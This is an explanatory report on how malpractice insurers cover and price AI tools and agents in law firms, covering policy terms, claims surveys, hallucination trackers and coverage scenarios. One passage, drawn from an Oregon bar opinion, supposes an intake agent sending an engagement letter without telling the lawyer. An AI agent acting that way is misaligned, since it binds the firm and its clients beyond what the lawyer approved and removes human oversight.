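# How malpractice insurers price and constrain the use of AI agents in law firms

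## What does a law firm's malpractice insurance do, and what is an AI agent in legal work?

Lawyers' professional liability (LPL) insurance covers claims that a lawyer's professional work caused someone a loss. American lawyers mostly call it malpractice insurance, and British lawyers call it professional indemnity insurance. A client whose lawyer misses a filing deadline or leaves a bad clause in a contract can sue the firm for negligence. The insurer then pays for the firm's defence and any settlement or judgment, up to a limit. Lawyers now do much of their work with AI systems that search, summarise and draft. Some firms have also started to hand whole tasks to AI agents, which carry out several steps by using software, files or messages. When an agent's mistake costs a client money, the firm will claim on the same policy.

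### How a policy works

A hypothetical firm of 20 commercial lawyers in the United States has a malpractice policy with a limit of $5 million for each claim and $10 million for all claims in a year. The firm pays the first $50,000 of each claim itself. This amount is called the retention, or the deductible in many policies.

To apply for malpractice insurance, a firm lists its lawyers, the kinds of work they do, past claims, and any mistakes that might still lead to claims. An underwriter at the insurer uses the answers to decide whether to insure the firm, on what terms and for what premium. In Attorneys Advantage's *Lawyers Professional Liability Insurance Policy*, a January 2022 New York form from a programme of the broker Aon, the insurer promises coverage "in reliance upon the statements" in the application. If a statement was materially untrue, an insurer may try to rescind the policy,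 which means cancelling it from its start.

In the insuring agreement of the New York form, the insurer promises to pay damages that the firm legally owes because of an error or omission in its "professional legal services". That term covers advice to a client but not a lawyer's vote as a director of another company, which the form expressly excludes. Work for a client still counts as legal services when non-lawyers do some or all of it. The drafters presumably had paralegals in mind.

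LPL policies are normally claims-made, which means that a policy covers claims first made while it is in force, whenever the error happened. If a lawyer at the firm makes a mistake in a contract in 2026 and the client complains in 2028, the 2028 policy covers the claim. For the policy to apply, the error must not predate its retroactive date, if it has one, and the firm must report the claim in time. The firm must also have had no reasonable basis, before its first policy with that insurer, to think it had made a mistake likely to lead to a claim. The wording in force when the client complains determines the cover, so an exclusion added in 2028 for a new technology can remove cover for work the firm did with it in 2026.

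Suppose the client settles for $600,000. The firm pays the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the other $550,000. Defence costs are extra, and policies treat them differently. Under the New York form, they do not reduce the limit. According to Allianz's entry in the American Bar Association's insurer directory, *Carriers A-L*, Allianz counts them toward the limit unless the firm pays extra, so each dollar spent on defence counsel leaves one dollar less for the claim.

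Law firms must pay some costs themselves. The New York form's definition of "damages" does not include court sanctions, fee refunds or the cost of redoing work. The insurer therefore does not pay if a judge fines a lawyer for citing a case that an AI system made up (a hallucination). Separate exclusions rule out entire kinds of claim, such as those over dishonest acts, missing client money, or legal work for a business in which the firm's own lawyers hold a large stake.

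The clause on related claims probably matters more for software than for people, because software can repeat one mistake many times. The New York form treats claims as a single claim if "any common fact" connects the errors logically or causally. Suppose a faulty AI system puts the same bad clause into contracts for 30 clients, and each loses $400,000, for a total of $12 million. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays no more than $5 million and the firm owes $7 million. If they count as 30 claims, the insurer pays up to the yearly cap of $10 million and the firm owes $2 million. When losses are small, the firm does better if they count as one claim. If each client lost $40,000, 30 separate claims would all fall under the retention and the firm would pay the whole $1.2 million, but it would pay only $50,000 on a single claim.

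Most policies last a year. At renewal the insurer can change the price, or change the terms by attaching a document called an endorsement. Under the New York form, a new exclusion counts as a "termination of coverage", which lets the firm buy extra time to report claims under the old terms. One extra year costs 100% of the annual premium and an unlimited period costs 225%. A firm that lost cover for AI errors could in principle buy this extra time to keep the old terms for its past work.

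### Who insures law firms

Commercial carriers such as Allianz and CNA sell LPL policies alongside many other kinds of insurance. Firms usually reach them through a broker, who takes the application to several insurers and negotiates price and wording for the firm.

Some firms own their insurer. Thirty-five law firms founded the mutual company ALAS in 1979, according to ALAS's *Our Story*. ALAS's *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it insured 224 firms with about 85,000 lawyers, including 95 of the 200 firms on the Am Law list of the largest American firms. ALAS alone offers up to $100 million per claim, while a large firm in the commercial market typically has to combine layers of coverage from several carriers. ALAS, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, says those carriers can take inconsistent positions on the same claim. That could become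 a problem if each carrier writes its own AI clause.

Bar-related insurers developed around state bar associations, and most are small. Members of their trade group, NABRICO, include Minnesota Lawyers Mutual and the Ohio Bar Liability Insurance Company. The rating agency AM Best follows 16 insurers that specialise in LPL, many of which write policies in only one state. Together they took in $728 million in direct premiums in 2025, according to *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Continue Growth Amid Emerging Risks* (2026), or about $45 million each on average. An insurer of that size will probably have few AI claims of its own for some time.

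Most American states do not require lawyers to buy malpractice insurance. Oregon does, and lawyers in private practice there get their basic cover from the state bar's fund. In Canada, members of the Law Society of Alberta share a group policy from the Alberta Lawyers Indemnity Association (ALIA, 2024). Firms in England and Wales choose their own insurer, but the regulator sets minimum terms.

All of these insurers face two old problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a firm might stop paying a second lawyer to check its court deadlines, because a missed one will cost it only the retention. Insurers use the retention partly to limit moral hazard, since it leaves the firm bearing some of the loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell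 them apart. A firm that privately doubts the quality of its past work has more reason to buy a high limit than a careful firm of the same size. Insurers usually address this through applications and screening. ALAS, for example, admits a new firm only after examining its claims history and how it manages risk.

### From a chatbot to an agent

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an AI agent receives a goal and works towards it without further prompting. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. The agent plans the work, runs the searches, corrects itself and writes the draft. *What is agentic AI and what does this mean for professionals* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve,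 describes a common design in which one AI system coordinates other software and passes sub-tasks to it. The firm warns that in this design, an early error that nobody notices can carry through every later step and make the final output worthless.

For insurance, the thing to look at is where a lawyer sees the work. The invented firm advises companies on supply contracts, and it could use AI on them in three ways:

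- An AI tool. A lawyer gives the contract to a chatbot, asks which clauses are unusual, reads the answer and writes the changes herself.
- A reviewed agent. The agent opens the contract, compares it with the client's standard terms, drafts the changes and a covering email, and stops. A lawyer signs off the finished work before it leaves the firm.
- An unreviewed agent. The agent does all of the same work and emails the proposed changes to the other side, with no lawyer in between.

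The invented firm has bought an agent of this sort, and one setting in the software decides whether it waits for approval. An insurer that reads the firm's application cannot see that setting unless it asks. (So-called AI-native law firms go further and build their whole service around such systems.)

Lawyers who review an agent's work can gradually stop checking it properly. Bhavik Desai, director of professional indemnity at the insurer Markel International, uses the phrase "cognitive surrender" for professionals who accept AI output without checking it enough. He argues in Intelligent Insurer's *Agentic AI is reshaping professional liability risk, says Markel's Desai* that the danger grows as the models improve, because people come to trust them as they would a confident colleague. A lawyer who approves 60 emails in ten minutes, for example, has formally signed them off without really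 reviewing them.

### How many lawyers use AI

The steepest growth figure comes from the 2026 Legal Industry Report of 8am, a company that sells software to law firms. It found that 69% of legal professionals use general-purpose generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for work, up from 31% in the previous edition and 27% in the one before that. The 69% includes anyone who uses such a tool for work, whether to polish an email or to draft a brief. According to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 8am surveyed more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025, so the newest figure is already over a year old. Only 47% of respondents were partners, while 24% were paralegals and 12% were administrative or support staff. About 83% worked alone or in firms of up to five lawyers.

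Only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose AI tools, rising to 58% among firms with more than 20 lawyers. Just 9% of respondents said their firm had a written AI policy and actively enforced it, while 43% said their firm had no formal policy and no plans for one. The gap between individual use (69%) and firm adoption (46%) suggests that a fair number of people use AI their firm never chose, and the partner who fills in the insurance application may not know about it.

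Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) covers only attorneys. Seventy percent of those at law firms use AI at least once a week, and the share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. These figures support the general picture but show slower growth.

Agents are much rarer. Furman reports in *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* that 15% of the more than 1,500 organisations in a Thomson Reuters survey already used agentic AI, and nearly a third had no plans to. The sample included tax firms, company departments and governments as well as law firms. The survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, so the share is probably higher by now.

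### What the profession's rules demand

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, of July 2024, applies the existing conduct rules to generative AI. It says competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of the particular tool's abilities and limits, and to check its output to a degree that fits the tool and the task. To protect confidentiality, they must weigh the risk of disclosure before entering client information, and they need the client's informed consent if the tool learns from what users type in. To meet their duty of supervision, managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI use and make sure staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, and each state makes its own binding rules.

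State bars have since turned to agents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to sign up a client. It might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer, and the recipient could reasonably conclude that the firm now represents them. The opinion calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's independent actions. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the duty in the opinion is to supervise the company that provides the service. The opinion does not treat the agent itself as a kind of junior assistant.

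The State Bar of California's stricter *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers not to let an agent give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer, or send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". Lawyers must oversee a system more closely the more autonomy it has. The Daily Journal article objects that this is hard to reconcile with the technology, since an agent by definition works without someone approving each step. The objection has some force for the steps in the middle of a task, but less for the last one, because a lawyer can read an email before it goes out without having watched the agent write it.

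If the invented firm practised in California and its approval setting let the agent email suppliers without a lawyer's review, the firm would go against the guidance even if the changes were good. That alone would not make it liable to its client, because under the ABA's model rules, breaking a conduct rule does not by itself create a malpractice claim. A court may still treat the breach as evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care.

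## What do claims data show about losses from AI in legal work?

U.S. insurers say they have started to receive AI-related malpractice claims against law firms, but nobody has published their number or cost. Most of the available numbers come from lists of court decisions criticizing briefs for invented citations, not from clients' claims for money. Most firms on those lists are also much smaller than the firms in the main insurance survey.

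### What insurers report

Eileen Garczynski of the broker EPIC polled senior claims executives at 13 malpractice insurers for the May 2026 edition of its survey. Together, they insure more than 80% of the Am Law 200. Seven insurers reported more AI-related claims in the past year. Eight reported more malpractice claims overall, the first rise in five years.

A year earlier, the insurers EPIC polled had named AI risks among their main worries, along with cyber attacks and poor oversight of attorneys. Garczynski told Snape that underwriters in earlier surveys asked firms about AI but "weren't actually seeing claims" (*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, 2026).

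The new answer is decent evidence that something changed, but a poor measure of how much. The figure of seven out of 13 counts insurers, so one whose AI claims rose from zero to one counts as much as one whose claims rose from 20 to 60. EPIC's announcement doesn't include the number or cost of AI claims, or a definition of "AI-related", which could cover anything from a fake citation to a complaint that a lawyer pasted a client's secrets into a chatbot. Large firms buy cover in layers from several insurers, so two of the seven could have been counting the same claim. The survey may also have left out ALAS, a big mutual insurer that many of the largest firms own. ALAS was not among the 11 insurers that EPIC named as participants in 2025, and the 2026 announcement does not list any participants.

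Nine of the 13 insurers surveyed had set aside more than $100 million for at least one claim in the previous two years, and two had paid out more than that on a single claim, according to *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026). The insurers reported 15 claims of this size, only one of which appears to have involved litigation. Most of the others presumably came from deals, since insurers attribute their largest losses to the sums at stake in transactions, the complexity of the documents and the difficulty of undoing a deal. Neither EPIC nor Sullivan connects any of the 15 claims to AI.

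Most of what malpractice insurers pay for comes from causes other than AI. Conflicts of interest, where a firm's duty to one client clashes with its duty to another or with its own interests, remain the leading error, and 46% of the 13 insurers ranked them first or second. Trusts and estates was among the three practice areas that produce the most claims for 77% of the insurers, and business transactions was for 53%. Eleven insurers were spending materially more on defence than a year before, and most planned to raise their rates.

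LAWPRO's *Preparedness Above All* gives the number and cost of claims for a very different group of lawyers, the roughly 33,000 in Ontario who receive compulsory cover from LAWPRO. In 2025 they reported 3,940 claims, just over 5% more than the year before, and the programme's costs rose 8% to C$102.6 million. About 89% of the claims that closed that year ended without payment to the claimant, though LAWPRO still paid for the defence in 55% of closed claims.

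LAWPRO's chart of the causes of claims has no category for AI. Poor communication accounts for 25% of claims, inadequate investigation for 23% and time management for 19%. If a lawyer relied on a case that a chatbot made up, the claim would probably be recorded as inadequate investigation or as an error of law (13%). If an AI calendar missed a court deadline, the claim would be classed as time management. LAWPRO attributes the growth in claims to other factors, including a larger profession and the return, after the pandemic, of automatic dismissals for delay. AI may have contributed too, but the chart can't show this because it sorts claims by type of human error.

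Conflicts of interest caused only 3% of LAWPRO's claims, though they rank first among errors for insurers of large American firms. The two sources count differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that small and large practices make different kinds of mistakes. Gallagher's *What the Claims Data Actually Says* (2026), from another American broker, ranks litigation highest for both the number and the size of claims. That is hard to reconcile with the transactional losses in the EPIC survey unless the two brokers are describing different firms. AI losses will probably also vary by firm size and practice area, so an insurer of small litigation practices should be careful about relying on the claims experience of one that covers deal lawyers.

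Losses from AI are not yet visible in insurers' financial results. AM Best lists AI adoption and cybersecurity among the emerging risks for lawyers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Legal Professional Liability Insurers Post Strong Results Despite Rising Social Inflation Pressures*.

### What the lists of court decisions count

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on content invented by an AI system. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

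Most of the cases on the list do not involve malpractice insurance, because the person who used AI had no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The most recent US breakdown is from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. When it downloaded the list on 12 October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The proportions were about the same in June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a 60–40 split among 1,058 American cases.

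An entry may record only a warning or an order to explain a citation. According to Vaquill, only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries are marked as including a professional sanction, and 158 include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. They are small by the standards of malpractice insurance, and the median is well below the $50,000 retention of the hypothetical 20-lawyer firm.

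A second American count comes from Testudo, an agency that arranges insurance for AI liability and so has a commercial interest in the problem. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reports that by May 2026 Testudo had tracked 720 incidents in which an attorney was sanctioned or disciplined over AI hallucinations, with a highest fine of $110,000 (presumably the Oregon one). The same article puts Charlotin's count at just over 370 decisions about lawyers. Testudo's total is nearly twice as large, although its criteria sound narrower, since Charlotin also includes lawyers who were only warned. Testudo may search more widely or count each lawyer separately, but the article does not explain the difference, so 720 is best treated as a rough figure.

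In the United Kingdom, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had 100 entries by October 2026, including suspected and disputed cases. Of these, 64% concerned people without a lawyer and 18% concerned lawyers or their teams, though Lee warns that the shares do not show which group makes more errors. In Canada, *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) counted 111 decisions that flagged fictitious citations. Some of those probably involved lawyers whom LAWPRO insures, but its chart does not show whether any of them led to a claim.

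The lists also lean heavily towards small practices. In a sample of 114 American lawyer cases up to October 2025, Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that half of the 129 firms involved were solo practices and another 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. EPIC's insurers cover large firms, so the cases on the court lists can't be assumed to be the ones behind the seven insurers' answer.

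The number of new decisions has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest counts may still grow as he finds older decisions. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. For American lawyers, the 2026 total has already passed last year's, with Vaquill counting 361 entries by mid-October, against 207 in all of 2025 and 14 in 2024. Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

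### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

The most prominent incident of 2026 involved Sullivan & Cromwell, a firm at the top of the market. On 9 April, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in the case of Prince Global Holdings, a company incorporated in the British Virgin Islands. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Insurance Insider US puts the number of errors at more than 40.

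Sullivan & Cromwell's own checks missed the errors, which opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, learned of the errors on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday, 18 April, according to Above the Law (2026). He admitted that some of them were AI hallucinations and attached a list. The firm had also reviewed its other filings in the case, and he reported no further errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

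Sullivan & Cromwell had policies on AI use and required its lawyers to take training, so an underwriter who asked about either before the motion would have been reassured. The episode was also unusually easy to collect data on, because the opponent had good reason to check the citations, the documents were on a court docket, and the firm apologized within nine days of filing.

### Why a sanction is not a malpractice claim

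A judge sanctions a lawyer for conduct toward the court, but a client who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the lawyer's work fell below the standard of care and caused the client a loss. If the mistake happened in a lawsuit, the client usually has to show that the case would have gone better without it. That is difficult when the court spots a fake citation early and lets the lawyer file a corrected brief. In the Prince Global case, Sullivan & Cromwell's client would need to point to some harm, such as a delay in the emergency relief it had requested. The firm's embarrassment and the hours it spent rereading its filings would not count as harm to the client.

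Some sanctions do hurt clients. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer from the case after finding false quotations that ChatGPT had produced, according to Charlotin's list. A client in that position has to find a new lawyer and pay for the time that lawyer spends learning the file, which could lead to a malpractice claim. The firm has to pay any fine itself under policies like the New York form, which don't cover court sanctions.

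Writers on the subject often confuse court sanctions with malpractice claims. Under a heading for documented cases of AI malpractice, Thomson Reuters' *How consumer AI tools create hidden malpractice risks for law firms* first lists the $5,000 fine that a Manhattan judge imposed in 2023 on two lawyers who had cited cases from ChatGPT. That fine was a sanction in their client's suit against an airline, not the result of a claim against the lawyers. (Thomson Reuters sells a legal AI product that the page recommends instead.) A 2026 dispute in Tennessee is even easier to misread because it involved both a malpractice claim and AI errors. The Reaves Law Firm sued Baker Donelson, which had represented it in an employment case that ended in a judgment of more than $3.6 million against Reaves. The claims included malpractice, but the AI errors were in Reaves's own brief in the new lawsuit. Bloomberg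 Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that Reaves must pay Baker Donelson for them.

As of early December 2026, no client seems to have filed a widely reported lawsuit blaming a loss on its own lawyer's AI error. Testudo has said that AI vendors are not being named in negligence cases where a firm relied on AI output. That suggests Testudo knows of such cases, but Insurance Insider US does not identify one.

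The absence of a well-known lawsuit is compatible with what EPIC's insurers reported. For insurance purposes, a claim begins when a client demands money, and many claims end in a private settlement. LAWPRO closed 3,823 files in 2025 and lists results for only 14 trials. A client may also not know that AI played a part. If a contract has a bad clause, the client will complain about the clause, and the insurer may not learn whether a person or a model wrote it until its defence lawyer interviews the firm.

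Losses from agents are even harder to find. EPIC's question about AI-related claims did not separate agents from chatbots, and LAWPRO's chart has no category for either. Charlotin records the AI tool, but by Vaquill's count that field reads "Implied" or "Unidentified" for 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries. None of these sources identifies a client's loss that an agent caused. There may have been few such losses, since agents were still rare in law firms when Thomson Reuters surveyed them.

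### Errors that have not surfaced yet

Most AI-assisted legal work is recent, as the growth in AI use in 8am's surveys suggests, and malpractice claims often take years to appear. Suppose the invented firm used an AI tool in 2026 to draft a supply contract, and the tool left out a clause making the supplier pay for late deliveries. The client would have no reason to notice until a delivery came late, perhaps in 2029, and the insurer would have no record of the mistake before then.

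Mistakes in wills can take longer to lead to claims. Estate claims often involve challenges to documents that the lawyer prepared years earlier, as Gallagher notes, and the person who could have explained what they meant has usually died. EPIC's insurers also named trusts and estates more often than any other practice area. If AI tools are introducing mistakes into wills now, insurers may be paying for them in the 2040s.

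Transactional errors also lack the check that exposed Sullivan & Cromwell. In court, an opponent looks for mistakes in each brief, and the judge's clerks can look up every case. In a negotiation, the other side may well notice a mistake that favours it and keep quiet. Most contracts are then filed away, and if the deal goes well, nobody tests the faulty clause. This is a reason to expect the court lists to understate AI errors most in transactional work, where most of the 15 largest claims seem to have arisen.

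Litigation has hidden errors too. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Every case in such a brief can be real, so software that checks for invented citations won't flag it, and the opponent has no reason to object to a concession. A client who loses because of such a concession has a better malpractice claim than one whose lawyer cited a fake case and corrected it a week later. As models invent fewer cases, Charlotin's count could keep falling while the errors that cost clients money stay level or grow.

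### How much work does AI touch?

To price AI risk, an insurer needs to know how much work firms do with AI as well as how many claims that work produces. Suppose firms use AI on 10,000 matters, which lead to 10 claims, and work without it on 40,000 matters, which lead to 20. The AI matters produce fewer claims, but their claim rate is twice as high, at one per 1,000 matters compared with one per 2,000. The insurer also has to compare similar kinds of work, because a firm may start by giving AI its simplest tasks.

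Nobody publishes the number of AI-assisted matters, and most firms could not supply it because so many people use tools their firm never chose. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, gives a rough estimate for court work. It divides about 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by about 955 documented hallucinations, and gets one hallucination for every 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. If lawyers or litigants had used it in one case out of 20, the rate would be about one for every 2,000 of those cases. The true rate would be higher still, because the 955 exclude errors that no judge wrote about.

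A proper comparison would need to count the claims that AI prevents, which leave no record. For example, a tool that reminds a lawyer of a filing deadline might prevent one of the time-management errors behind 19% of LAWPRO's claims. LAWPRO is better placed than most insurers to study this because it insures all of a province's lawyers in private practice and knows how many there are. It can already calculate that it received roughly one claim for every eight of them in 2025, but it would still have to ask which of them used AI, and for what work.

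## Does a malpractice policy that says nothing about AI pay for an AI error?

A malpractice policy that doesn't mention AI usually pays for an AI error if the error was part of legal work for a client and cost that client money. It normally doesn't pay court sanctions or fee refunds, and it may pay nothing when an agent sends a client's money to the wrong place. The main dispute is over AI output that nobody checked, because some people in the insurance trade say that relying on it is not a legal service. No court seems to have ruled on that argument in an AI case.

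### What "silent AI" means

Silent AI is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither expressly grants nor excludes it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber". Twenty years ago, insurers realised that they were paying for hacking and data breaches under ordinary policies without having priced in the risk. They added exclusions and began to sell separate cyber policies.

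Most malpractice policies still don't mention AI. Sean Burke, a senior broker at Jencap, says in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* that the vast majority have no express AI exclusion. Underwriters have indicated to him that they will cover claims with an AI component when the firm used AI appropriately. A few insurers have started to add exclusions. Crawford, who represents policyholders, takes these exclusions as a strong sign that existing policies cover AI losses in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). They are some evidence of that, but insurers also add exclusions just to remove doubt about what a policy covers.

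A firm can sometimes stay covered under a silent policy after its insurer adds an AI exclusion. Suppose the invented firm discovers in 2026 that an AI tool left a clause out of a contract, and the client has not noticed. Under the Attorneys Advantage form for firms outside New York, the firm can report to its insurer the specific mistake, the harm that may follow and how it found out. If the client sues in 2029, the claim counts as a 2026 claim, so an exclusion added in 2028 does not apply. A general notice that the firm uses AI would not be specific enough.

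The five cases below use that form, which dates from January 2022 and does not mention AI. It is close to the New York version, except that defence costs beyond about $500,000 reduce the limit. The invented firm again has a $5 million limit per claim and a $50,000 retention, and the sums below leave out defence costs.

### An invented citation loses a motion

Suppose a law firm's client is suing a supplier for $400,000. The supplier asks the judge to dismiss the case, and a lawyer at the firm files a response that relies on a court decision a chatbot made up. The judge dismisses the case, and the client sues the firm.

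Writing a brief for a client is a legal service. The form defines a wrongful act as "any act, error, omission or personal injury" in the performance of such services, and this applies whatever tool the lawyer used. The client is seeking compensation for a lost case, which counts as damages. If the client can show that a proper brief would have won the full $400,000, the insurer pays $350,000 and the firm pays the remaining $50,000.

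The exclusion for dishonest and deliberately wrongful acts could apply if the lawyer later lies about the citation. LGWM's *AI Hallucinations and Legal Malpractice* predicts that coverage will depend mostly on what the lawyer does after discovering the error. A lawyer who promptly tells the court and corrects the brief has probably only been negligent, but one who keeps vouching for a case she knows is fake could lose her coverage. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 Manhattan case about citations invented by ChatGPT, the lawyers at first stood by them, and the judge found that they had acted in bad faith.

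Under the form, this exclusion applies only once a judgment, another formal decision or the lawyer's own written admission establishes the dishonesty. It does not apply to colleagues who took no part and did not stay passive after they found out. For them, though, the insurer pays only the part of the loss that exceeds the dishonest lawyer's stake in the firm.

The firm's cyber policy probably would not pay for the error. Cyber insurance typically covers security incidents and personal data breaches, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, and a false answer from a chatbot is usually neither.

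### Is unchecked work still a legal service?

Burke gives the example of a brief with six fictitious cases that the lawyer did not adequately verify. He thinks an insurer would refuse to pay because the lawyer was "outside the construct of a legal service". Bassingthwaighte, the risk manager of the malpractice insurer ALPS, also warns in *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* that an insurer could say a lawyer who blindly relied on a tool provided no professional service. If the lawyer chose not to check, the insurer might also invoke the exclusion for intentional acts. Neither writer cites a claim that an insurer refused on this ground.

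Lawyers for policyholders mostly think the argument that using AI is not a professional service is weak. Lowenstein Sandler's *Fake It Till You Break It* says the question "should not be a close call". It argues that the lawyer in *Mata* rendered a service by searching for cases and failed to render one by not checking them, and that malpractice policies cover both. LGWM likewise compares the failure to check citations with ordinary negligent research. But Lynda Bennett, who chairs Lowenstein Sandler's insurance recovery group, was more cautious in ABA Journal's *Does your professional liability insurance cover AI mistakes?*, published in early 2025. She warned that using AI tools may not meet the definition of a professional service, or that the resulting losses may not be covered, particularly if a court sanctions the lawyer.

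The policyholders have the better argument, at least under wording like this. The form's definition depends on what the firm was doing for the client, and filing a brief is legal work even when the lawyer does it badly. If careless work did not count as legal work, malpractice insurance would cover only lawyers who had been careful. An English judge has also said that using AI-invented cases without checking them amounts to negligence. In that case, described by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, a barrister cited five decisions that did not exist. The client still won, but the court cut the costs award by £7,000.

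Insurers have persuaded courts that some of the things lawyers do are not professional services, but the best-known examples are about money:

- In Massachusetts, an appeals court ruled that billing is not a professional service. The insurer therefore did not have to cover a judgment against a lawyer over about $950,000 in fees, according to Wiley's *Billing for Legal Services Does Not Constitute "Professional Services"* (2003).
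- A federal appeals court reached the same result for a firm that allegedly diverted a settlement payment to cover its client's unpaid bills. Wiley describes the ruling in *Attorneys' Alleged Diversion of Settlement Payment Does Not Constitute Professional Services* (2009).

Neither ruling held that a badly researched brief stops being legal work. In a 2020 California case, an insurer had to defend a law firm even though the complaint alleged that the firm was doing "reputation management" rather than legal work. The complaint also described services related to law, which was enough to trigger the duty to defend, as Wiley explains in *Despite Allegation that Law Firm Was Not Providing "Legal Advice"*.

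Insurers still go to court over what counts as "the performance of legal services". Bloomberg Law's *LA Law Firm Hit With Insurer Suit Over $100 Million Fraud Case* (2025) reports that an insurer owned by Loews sued to avoid defending Knight Law Group, which Ford had accused of billing fraud, arguing that the alleged conduct was not part of those services. A firm with an AI claim could face the same argument from its insurer, even though the argument is weak.

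LGWM found no reported appellate decision on whether malpractice insurance covers a client's losses from AI hallucinations. There also seems to be no publicly reported case of an insurer refusing such a claim. This is only weak evidence that insurers are paying, since they normally refuse claims by private letter. An insurer can also defend the firm under a reservation of rights, paying for the defence while keeping the right to refuse to pay the damages. If the case then settles, nobody may ever need to decide whether the policy covers the loss. One source told Insurance Insider US in May 2026 that a single large refusal under a silent policy would be enough to make firms ask for express AI cover.

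### A reviewed agent misses a clause

The firm's agent compares a supply contract with the client's standard terms and fails to flag that the clause on late deliveries is missing. A lawyer reads the agent's work and approves it without catching the omission. Late deliveries then cost the client $600,000.

This is the easiest of the five cases. The lawyer was advising a client, the missing clause is an omission, and the client's loss counts as damages. Nobody acted dishonestly. Since the policy form already covers work by nonlawyers, it should not matter much that software did the first review. The insurer pays $550,000, but not for the hours the firm spends fixing the contract.

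Insurers may in future want to distinguish human mistakes from system faults. The Lloyd's Market Association suggests that an underwriter might cover a person's failure to detect an AI error but not a fault in the firm's own systems, which would generally fall to a cyber policy. In this example both occurred, so the two insurers could argue over which one caused the loss. If cyber policies don't usually cover wrong output, a loss blamed on the software might have no cover. A malpractice policy that doesn't mention AI avoids this problem because, as the association acknowledges, its wording does not separate claims involving generative AI from other claims.

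If a lawyer approved the contract without reading it, the dispute about unchecked work would arise again. The insurer would find it harder to win than in a case about a fake citation, because careful lawyers also miss clauses, so a missed clause alone does not prove that nobody read the contract.

### Client secrets go into a public chatbot

A lawyer at the firm pastes a client's confidential price list into a free chatbot and asks for a summary. The client finds out and sues, saying that a competitor has since obtained the prices.

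The lawyer was working for the client, so the disclosure is probably a wrongful act in the performance of legal services. The client may struggle to prove its loss, because it has to trace the competitor's knowledge to the chatbot. The Lloyd's Market Association mentions that a public model could later repeat what someone typed into it, which could create liability.

Bassingthwaighte thinks malpractice insurance quite possibly would not cover a claim like this. He says most policies exclude intentional acts, or breaches of confidentiality that did not result from negligence. The Attorneys Advantage form has no separate confidentiality exclusion, and it excludes intentional acts only if they are "deliberately wrongful". The lawyer meant to paste in the price list, but if she did not realise that the chatbot's owner could keep it, she probably did not mean to do anything wrong. A lawyer who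 knew that the firm had banned the tool would have a weaker case for coverage.

If the price list had come with personal data, the firm might also need to hire investigators and notify the people affected. The form reimburses up to $25,000 a year for those costs but does not cover regulatory fines. A cyber policy may offer more, but its insurer could object that there was no break-in.

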